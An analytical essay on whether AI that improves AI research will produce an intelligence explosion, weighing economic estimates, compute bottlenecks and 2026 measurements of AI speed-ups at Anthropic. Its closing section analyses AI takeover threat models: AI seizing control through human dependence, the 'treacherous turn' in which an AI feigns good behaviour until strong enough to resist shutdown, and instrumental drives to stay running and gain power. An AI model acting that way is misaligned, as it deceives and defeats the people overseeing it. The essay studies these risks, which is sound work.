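Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, which favours acceleration. But only two of the nine ranges lie entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Chollet's linear case, r = 0.5, is near the bottom of several ranges and outside others.

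The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because nobody knows what to count as research effort. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains the improvements significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

Eth and Davidson adjusted the published figures by judgement. They first raised r to a range of about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, each of which they thought might double r. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which would not be the case in a purely software-driven explosion.

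Two of the four figures that Tadepalli combined to estimate how fast efficiency improves show how much this could matter. One is a 3.2-fold gain per year, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. The other comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else over the eleven years. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the 3.2-fold annual gain alone would put r at about 1.4, while the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years would put it at about 0.1. If the lower value is closer to what researchers could achieve with fixed computing power, an explosion from software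 alone would fail at once.

### When computing power stays fixed

In the simple model, twice as much thinking produces twice as much research. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a company can't double its data centres as quickly as it can improve its software.

Economists describe this kind of constraint with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, neither can replace the other at all. Below 1, a fixed amount of one input puts a ceiling on output, and above 1 there is no ceiling. Let L be the amount of thinking and C the computing power for experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5,

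> research output = 2 × C × L ÷ (C + L)

If C and L both start at 1, output is 1. If AI raises L to 10 while C stays at 1, output rises to 1.8. If L rises to 1,000, output is 1.998. In this example, even unlimited AI labour can at most double research output.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. If the weights stay equal, an elasticity of σ caps research output at 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's level. That is 16 times for an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 times for 0.9. At 16 times today's output, a year's worth of research would take a little over three weeks. An elasticity below 1 therefore guarantees a bottleneck but can still allow a great deal of progress first.

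*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, r above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

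Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They analysed them in two ways and got opposite answers:

- With computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That is how buyers behave when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one.
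- With the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, it was −0.10. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, although computing itself became cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive apparently can't do without it. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

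The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated the price of computing, and it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they used a different method. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the two values are on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

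The disagreement is mainly about which experiments AI research needs. Eth and Davidson note that better software reduces the computing power needed for a given kind of experiment, so researchers might one day train something like GPT-3 on a laptop. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Many capable AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs beforehand and stop each run as soon as they had learned enough from it.

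In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better software improves the experiments and the largest models alike, so on fixed hardware the number of experiments near the largest size stays the same. If researchers could learn from experiments a thousandth of that size, they could run a thousand times as many, but this would be a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. Nobody has shown that AI could do this, or that research will always need large experiments.

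Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and colleagues published in 2026, lists human labour, data, and the computing power for training and running AI as possible shortages. Training time also limits the pace, since a company that needs several months to train each new model can't produce a new generation every week, however quickly its AI thinks. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for instance, the company could train a model in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power as before.

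### Research that AI only partly automates

AI might also speed up most of AI research but leave the rest to people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's gains in any field depend on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

Tadepalli built his model around this problem. He objected to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore has to become more efficient and also learn to do new tasks, and neither can replace the other. If it became more efficient but could not do new tasks, the remaining tasks would go only as fast as people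 could do them. If it could do more tasks but did not become more efficient, the company would have to spread the same computing power over all of them, and its AI workforce would not grow.

An explosion then requires two returns to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are 1.07, as shown in the table above. For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. This gave capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. It also treats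 96 tasks from a test suite as representative of AI research, which may be optimistic.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for his inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He stresses that this isn't a probability, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Learning how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

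Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a limited supply would stop an explosion. It also leaves out the full automation of research, and treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion more likely in the model, while the other two choices may make it less likely.

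### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the hypothesis that its general intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. His position resembles Chollet's, but he argues for it in more detail. The hypothesis he disputes is stronger than the claim that r is above 1 when AI first automates research, because it requires r to stay above 1 for a long time.

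He considers the hypothesis extraordinary and so asks for unusually strong evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth well but implied an infinite world population by 2026. Growth that accelerates for a while often levels off, so a few years of r above 1 would not establish his opponents' claim. But the warning applies less to a short acceleration, which could still take AI well beyond human ability.

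He is right that good ideas become harder to find, and that this would hold for AI researchers too, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from who works on them. The growth model already includes this effect, however. He is also right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the productivity of the AI workforce compounds as well, and r measures which of the two grows faster.

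Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the rest stay as they are, the whole process is only ten times faster. This holds when the steps can't replace one another at all. Tadepalli's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.61, and at that value, automating nine-tenths of the work in his model raises the ceiling about 370-fold. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another, though getting near it would take a lot of computing power.

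He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. As with the transistor comparison, this result depends partly on the scale used. In chess and Go, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

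Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's task lengths, first published in 2025, have grown exponentially, but they only partly answer him because the computing power behind the models did too. A better answer is that if software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI, so the growth model does not need the AI to become twice as intelligent. But more copies help only with tasks the AI can already do, as Tadepalli's example of the first-year students shows.

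Thorstad is most convincing against the older arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that any increase in machines' intelligence would always bring at least a proportional increase in their ability to design machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the claim will always hold. Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as machines get better. The eighteenfold rise in research effort shows that his assumption of constant effort is false.

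He goes too far, though, in concluding that the corrected history counts against an explosion. Chips improved by about 22 doublings while improving them became only about four doublings harder, and a process that fed such gains back into its own research would accelerate. His only remaining objection is that nobody has shown that gains in hardware or software turn into research ability at anything like that rate.

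His last reason is physical limits, which nearly everyone accepts. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to 0, because a fixed amount of hardware can do only so much. They expect the limit to be far above human level, partly because companies will probably train the first AI that can automate AI research with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. Yudkowsky compared the appeal to limits to thinking a supernova is safe because it is not infinitely hot.

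Chollet was right that self-improving AI will meet bottlenecks, but his argument doesn't show that they will limit progress before AI far surpasses people. Whether they do depends on how far r is from 1 with fixed hardware, how long it stays at that value, and how well careful thinking can replace large experiments. Current estimates are consistent with both the linear progress he predicts and an explosion.

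## How much AI has sped up AI research

If an intelligence explosion is coming, AI should improve faster and faster as it takes over more AI research. Chollet expects progress to stay roughly steady even as companies automate more of the work, because each gain runs into a new bottleneck. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies for people to compare both predictions with the companies' actual progress.

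AI could speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that people and new computers together improve AI by one point a year, and that each point makes research productive enough to add another half a point. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two points a year, so AI doubles the pace of progress but doesn't keep increasing it. An explosion requires each point to lead to more than one further point, so that the sum has no limit and progress keeps accelerating.

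### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. In May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

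In September, Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their accuracy depends on the models' judgement.

OpenAI claimed the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, notes that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February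 to about $600 in late August. The chart shows how much researchers use the agents, but not how much they gain from them.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the Mythos Preview result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

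In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

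Choosing what to do next is harder for AI. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked Claude models to propose the next step after seeing only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's step with the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' steps better only about 20% of the time.

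*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit Anthropic's finding that its models are better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Agents did much better in Anthropic's safety experiment, perhaps because they had a score to aim at.

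### How much faster researchers work

Researchers' own estimates of their gains vary widely. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they finished their tasks. These can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the reported gains as between 1.4 and 2 times. It also mentions a well-known 2025 experiment in which AI made programmers less productive, so people's impressions can be badly wrong.

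Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding and all other research work count equally and their effects multiply, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Kwa assumed that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that code is no wordier. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

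Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up researchers would not measure how fast AI improves. Anthropic found that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and that its employees had more new ideas than the company could pursue. It therefore also estimates the overall pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2.

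Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, again reported no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card is therefore evidence against a doubling by that date, but not against a smaller speed-up.

### Straight lines and exponentials

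Saying that AI improves twice as fast requires a unit of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. On this scale, progress looks linear, as Chollet would predict.

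METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. By that measure, progress over much the same period looks explosive. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about twelve hours two years later. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year.

The scales differ because Epoch's index works like an earthquake scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At that rate, a company would need almost nine times as much computing power every year, or equivalent improvements in software, to gain 14 points a year. The straight line on Epoch's index and the exponential curve on METR's scale therefore represent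 roughly the same progress.

Chollet's prediction of "roughly linear" progress is incomplete because it doesn't specify what is being measured. Steady progress on Epoch's index would agree with him if he meant benchmark points, but contradict him if he meant the amount of useful work AI can do. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, makes a similar forecast with the same problem. An intelligence explosion is just as hard to recognise from the shape of a curve on one scale.

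A sudden change of pace is easier to interpret, because it appears on both scales at the same date. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, Epoch's line becomes twice as steep and METR's doubling time halves. But the change may have causes other than AI. *METR Time Horizons* found that growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and faster afterwards. Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so AI can hardly have caused much of that earlier acceleration.

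### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far of an acceleration due to AI came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

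METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

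When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The steady line on Epoch's index contradicts METR's result less than it seems to, because the index covers only public models. METR also had data on three internal models that, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, are better than any the public has seen. If METR is right, Epoch's line should steepen when models of that strength are released.

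METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR also thought that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People were still directing the research and using AI as an assistant.

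Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of "the evidence we found most informative". In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

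Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed, the company said that Claude would be able to discover ways of saving computing power "entirely by itself". But a large enough speed-up would also oblige Anthropic to take stricter safety measures. METR had neither motive, so its agreement that the speed-up was large is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statement, though it is still one organisation's judgement about one company.

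Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed that threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter to the dispute about an intelligence explosion. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

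### What it takes to double the pace

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI must have sped up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training, and only the software has sped up. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four means that software has to contribute three. Depending on how much each contributed before, Cotra estimates that software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
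2. Software research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two are equally important and the supply of computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling research output requires researchers to work nine times as fast, because √9 is 3. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need ever more help from AI just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is about tenfold.

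The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with Claude Mythos 5. The newer estimate is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but it comes from informal polls and interviews, and her figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

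Her second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power. If experiments are a tighter bottleneck, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could only double research output, which is less than the 2.5 to 3 times she needs. So that example was too pessimistic about current AI research if METR's central estimates are right, but it may not have been if the true speed-up is nearer 1.3.

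Cotra expects a feedback loop in which each better model speeds up researchers more. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her third step works against the loop, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect grows faster.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer that question with published data. They looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company gets no more people or computers. In simplified form, their condition is

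> returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better software > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent improving it had each grown about threefold a year. From Epoch's data, they estimated that making software 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Each one-point gain must therefore raise a company's research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

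To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no help at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so they concluded that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high, and researchers are only one input to research, so the true figure may be lower than 9%.

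In these terms, the strength of the loop was about 0.56. As in the example with half a point, such a loop doesn't explode, but it eventually raises the pace of progress to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times what it would otherwise be. That is close to what METR found two months later. METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67, all too weak for an explosion. This conversion assumes the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than calculated here, and its strength could already be above 1.

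The newer self-reports don't show that it is. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain in March and a twelvefold gain in October. That threefold increase would meet the 15% threshold only if the models had improved by less than about eight points in between. At twice Epoch's usual pace, they would have improved by about 16 points in those seven months, and the estimated gain would have grown by only 7% per point. But the employees answered different polls about different models, so this calculation is even rougher than the original. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their own calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

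Ramez Naam was more sceptical in his September essay, which first appeared on the blog Noahpinion. He saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks and estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. If he meant strength in the same sense as Cunningham and colleagues, the loop's strength would now be between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would be speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%. METR's central estimate is far above that, though the low end of its range is not. Naam wrote before METR's report, and his estimate now looks too low for Anthropic. He may still be right that there is no explosion, because the loop could be several times as strong as he thought and have a strength below 1.

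Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could be temporary. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. For example, if a company's programs use half of what its chips can do, AI can at most double their speed. They call such episodes growth spurts. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help optimise AI software from the broader ones that most jobs require. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, so it could reflect a narrow acceleration.

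Lambert gives more practical reasons to think the loop weakens as it grows. He argues that AI agents are good at improving one metric at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without breaking what already works. He also thinks that extra agents soon stop helping. One researcher can direct three or four agents, perhaps thirty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and agents running on similar models tend to try similar things. Finally, he argues that companies will not give AI billions of dollars of computing power without people deciding how to use it. Anthropic's trouble with code review supports his point about the limits of human attention. However, METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year.

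*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop as important and neglected. It also argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential. At Anthropic, training runs for three successive internal models finished in July, August to September, and September to October. These dates suggest that each round of the loop may be short, but training runs can overlap, so the gaps between finish dates don't show how long a model takes to influence its successor.

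Many experts considered the risk of an explosion serious even before METR's report. The September warning came from Hinton and Bengio, who helped to found modern AI, and from others including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark can see data that outsiders can't, which gives their concern some weight, but a warning that an explosion could happen doesn't show how strong the feedback is. Clark had said in May that there was a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective computing power, meaning hardware and software efficiency combined, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8%. A doubling at one company by late 2026 is faster than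 most of these experts and forecasters seem to have expected.

If the feedback is below the threshold, progress at Anthropic should settle at a new pace, perhaps two or three times the old one, and its index should again rise in a straight line. The line should keep getting steeper if the feedback is above the threshold, even without faster growth in staff or computing power. One bend is consistent with either case, and a second bend would be much stronger evidence for an explosion.

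## Whether low risk follows from the absence of an explosion

Takeover risk is the risk that AI systems end up in control against human wishes. Chollet denies an intelligence explosion and also thinks takeover is unlikely, but his own statements connect the two views only loosely. Readers can easily assume that he infers low risk from the absence of an explosion, because AI that won't rapidly become far more capable than people may seem unable to take over.

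### What Chollet has said about takeover

Chollet's 2017 essay treats the threat to humanity as part of the story he wanted to refute. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that believers in an explosion regard intelligence as a superpower that gives "almost supernatural capabilities" to shape the environment. He also complained that this science-fiction story was misleading the public debate about AI's risks. This implies that much of the danger disappears if an explosion is implausible, but he didn't say how much would remain.

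In March 2018 he published an essay that his website lists as *What Worries Me About AI*. He worried about the "highly scalable manipulation of human behavior" by companies and governments, as quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018). Because this is misuse by people, the essay shows that he takes some AI risks seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks an AI takeover is.

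In a 2019 interview on the AI Podcast, Lex Fridman asked Chollet about existential threats. Chollet asked whether he meant "the singularity narrative where robots just take over". Fridman replied that the threat required only a loss of control over algorithms, not a singularity. Chollet agreed that some trends were concerning, but he didn't want to predict the dangers of AI 50 or 100 years ahead. He added that society was handing more and more decisions to algorithms, with very little supervision. His question suggests that he associated takeover with an explosion, but he did not claim that the risk was low.

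He said more in June 2024 on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Carroll first asked whether AI could program a smarter AI and so raise itself to greater and greater intelligence. Chollet explained why he thought this wouldn't work. Carroll then said he guessed that Chollet would not give a large probability to AI taking over the world. Chollet agreed, but for other reasons:

- AGI did not exist, and nothing available at the time would lead to it.
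- Intelligence is only an ability. It doesn't come with goals, values or autonomy, so someone would have to "engineer the danger very deliberately".
- Nobody can usefully plan for the risks of a technology whose form is still unknown.

He also said that people might use AGI for bad purposes, just as they can use an energy source to make clean power or a bomb.

So only Carroll argued that takeover was unlikely because self-improvement would fail. Chollet also thought takeover was unlikely, but none of his reasons was about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. His first reason is also out of date, because he gave the interview six months before the o3 result, after which he predicted that AGI would arrive much sooner.

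### From no explosion to no takeover

Although Chollet has not set out the inference, it is worth stating in full, because it is the obvious way to get from his best-known view to low risk:

1. AI could take control against human wishes only if it were far more capable than people and their institutions.
2. Only an intelligence explosion would make it that much more capable.
3. There will be no intelligence explosion.
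4. Therefore the risk of takeover is negligible.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are certain, but each of them is doubtful.

An AI would need an enormous advantage to defeat a prepared and united humanity, but control can also change hands without one. Officers can stage a successful coup without being cleverer than the government they remove, because it has already put them in charge of the weapons. Similarly, if people came to depend on AI systems to run banks, power grids and armies, those systems might not need to be vastly more capable than their owners to take control. Chollet's remark about handing decisions to algorithms with little supervision describes an early form of this dependence.

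A large gap can open slowly, so the claim that only an explosion could open one is false as it stands. An ability that improved by a steady 10% a year would reach about ten times its starting level after 24 years. Chollet believes there is room for such a gap. In his 2020 interview on the AI Podcast, he said that intelligence probably has a hard limit but that he didn't think humans were "anywhere near" it.

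The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees took millions of years to open, without an intelligence explosion, yet chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since people can design AI, study it and pass laws about it, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. A better version of the premise would therefore be that only an explosion could open the gap before people had time to respond. Even without an explosion, people might not use that time well.

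An explosion also remains possible. Estimates of the returns to research are consistent with both steady progress and rapid acceleration. Chollet's answer to Carroll gives two reasons to doubt an explosion. He said that an AI that produced more ideas would help little, because AI researchers already have plenty of ideas and testing them takes far more resources than thinking of them. Anthropic later reported, similarly, that its employees had more ideas than the company could pursue. Chollet also said that automated searches for better neural-network designs had used a great deal of computing power without producing any design that became popular.

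However, he was mainly discussing language models that, in his view, could only recombine what they had seen. He argued that a model that couldn't solve an ARC puzzle a four-year-old could do was not going to invent AGI. Models have since learned to solve such puzzles, so that part of his answer no longer applies.

The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that AI could not yet repeatedly help build better successors with minimal human guidance, though leading models were beginning to show forms of autonomy associated with the early stages of an explosion. The absence of an explosion by then is weak evidence for Chollet's view, because his opponents expected one only after AI could do most of the research.

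### Which steps of Bostrom's argument need speed

A fast takeoff matters to only some steps of the classic argument for takeover risk in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals combined. If the AI then pursued goals that people didn't share, nobody could stop it.

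A decisive advantage for one project depends heavily on speed. Suppose that two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. The leader's advantage is then

> 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

For a six-month lead, this gives:

| AI capability doubles every | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Month | 64 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

If "capability" means the efficiency of AI software, a leader ahead by a factor of 64 could run 64 times as many copies of the same AI as its rival on the same number of computers, which might be decisive. A lead of 1.2 times almost certainly would not be decisive, because the rival could make up the difference by buying more computers. Anyone who rules out very short doubling times therefore has good reason to doubt that one project would overpower the rest.

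But this gap is between one AI project and another, not between AI and people. If ten companies each had AI far beyond human ability, perhaps none could defeat the other nine, but people without AI might be unable to resist any of them. Bostrom also discussed outcomes with several powerful AI systems, and did not regard those outcomes as safe.

Speed also affects how much time people would have to correct mistakes. If finding and fixing a serious flaw takes six months, a one-year takeoff would allow two attempts and a ten-year takeoff would allow twenty. The extra time is probably the greatest benefit of gradual progress, but it depends on people noticing the flaws. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with different goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and acts on those goals only once it is strong enough. Twenty attempts would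 help little if the AI passed every test. A slow takeoff would still help somewhat, since less capable systems might attempt deception clumsily and give researchers a chance to catch them.

Two other parts of the argument do not depend on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal, so a very intelligent AI would not automatically want what people want. This is a claim about which minds are possible, and it would be just as true of an AI that took thirty years to build. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for most goals. An AI could therefore have a reason to seek power even if power was not its ultimate goal, and a slow takeoff would not change that reason.

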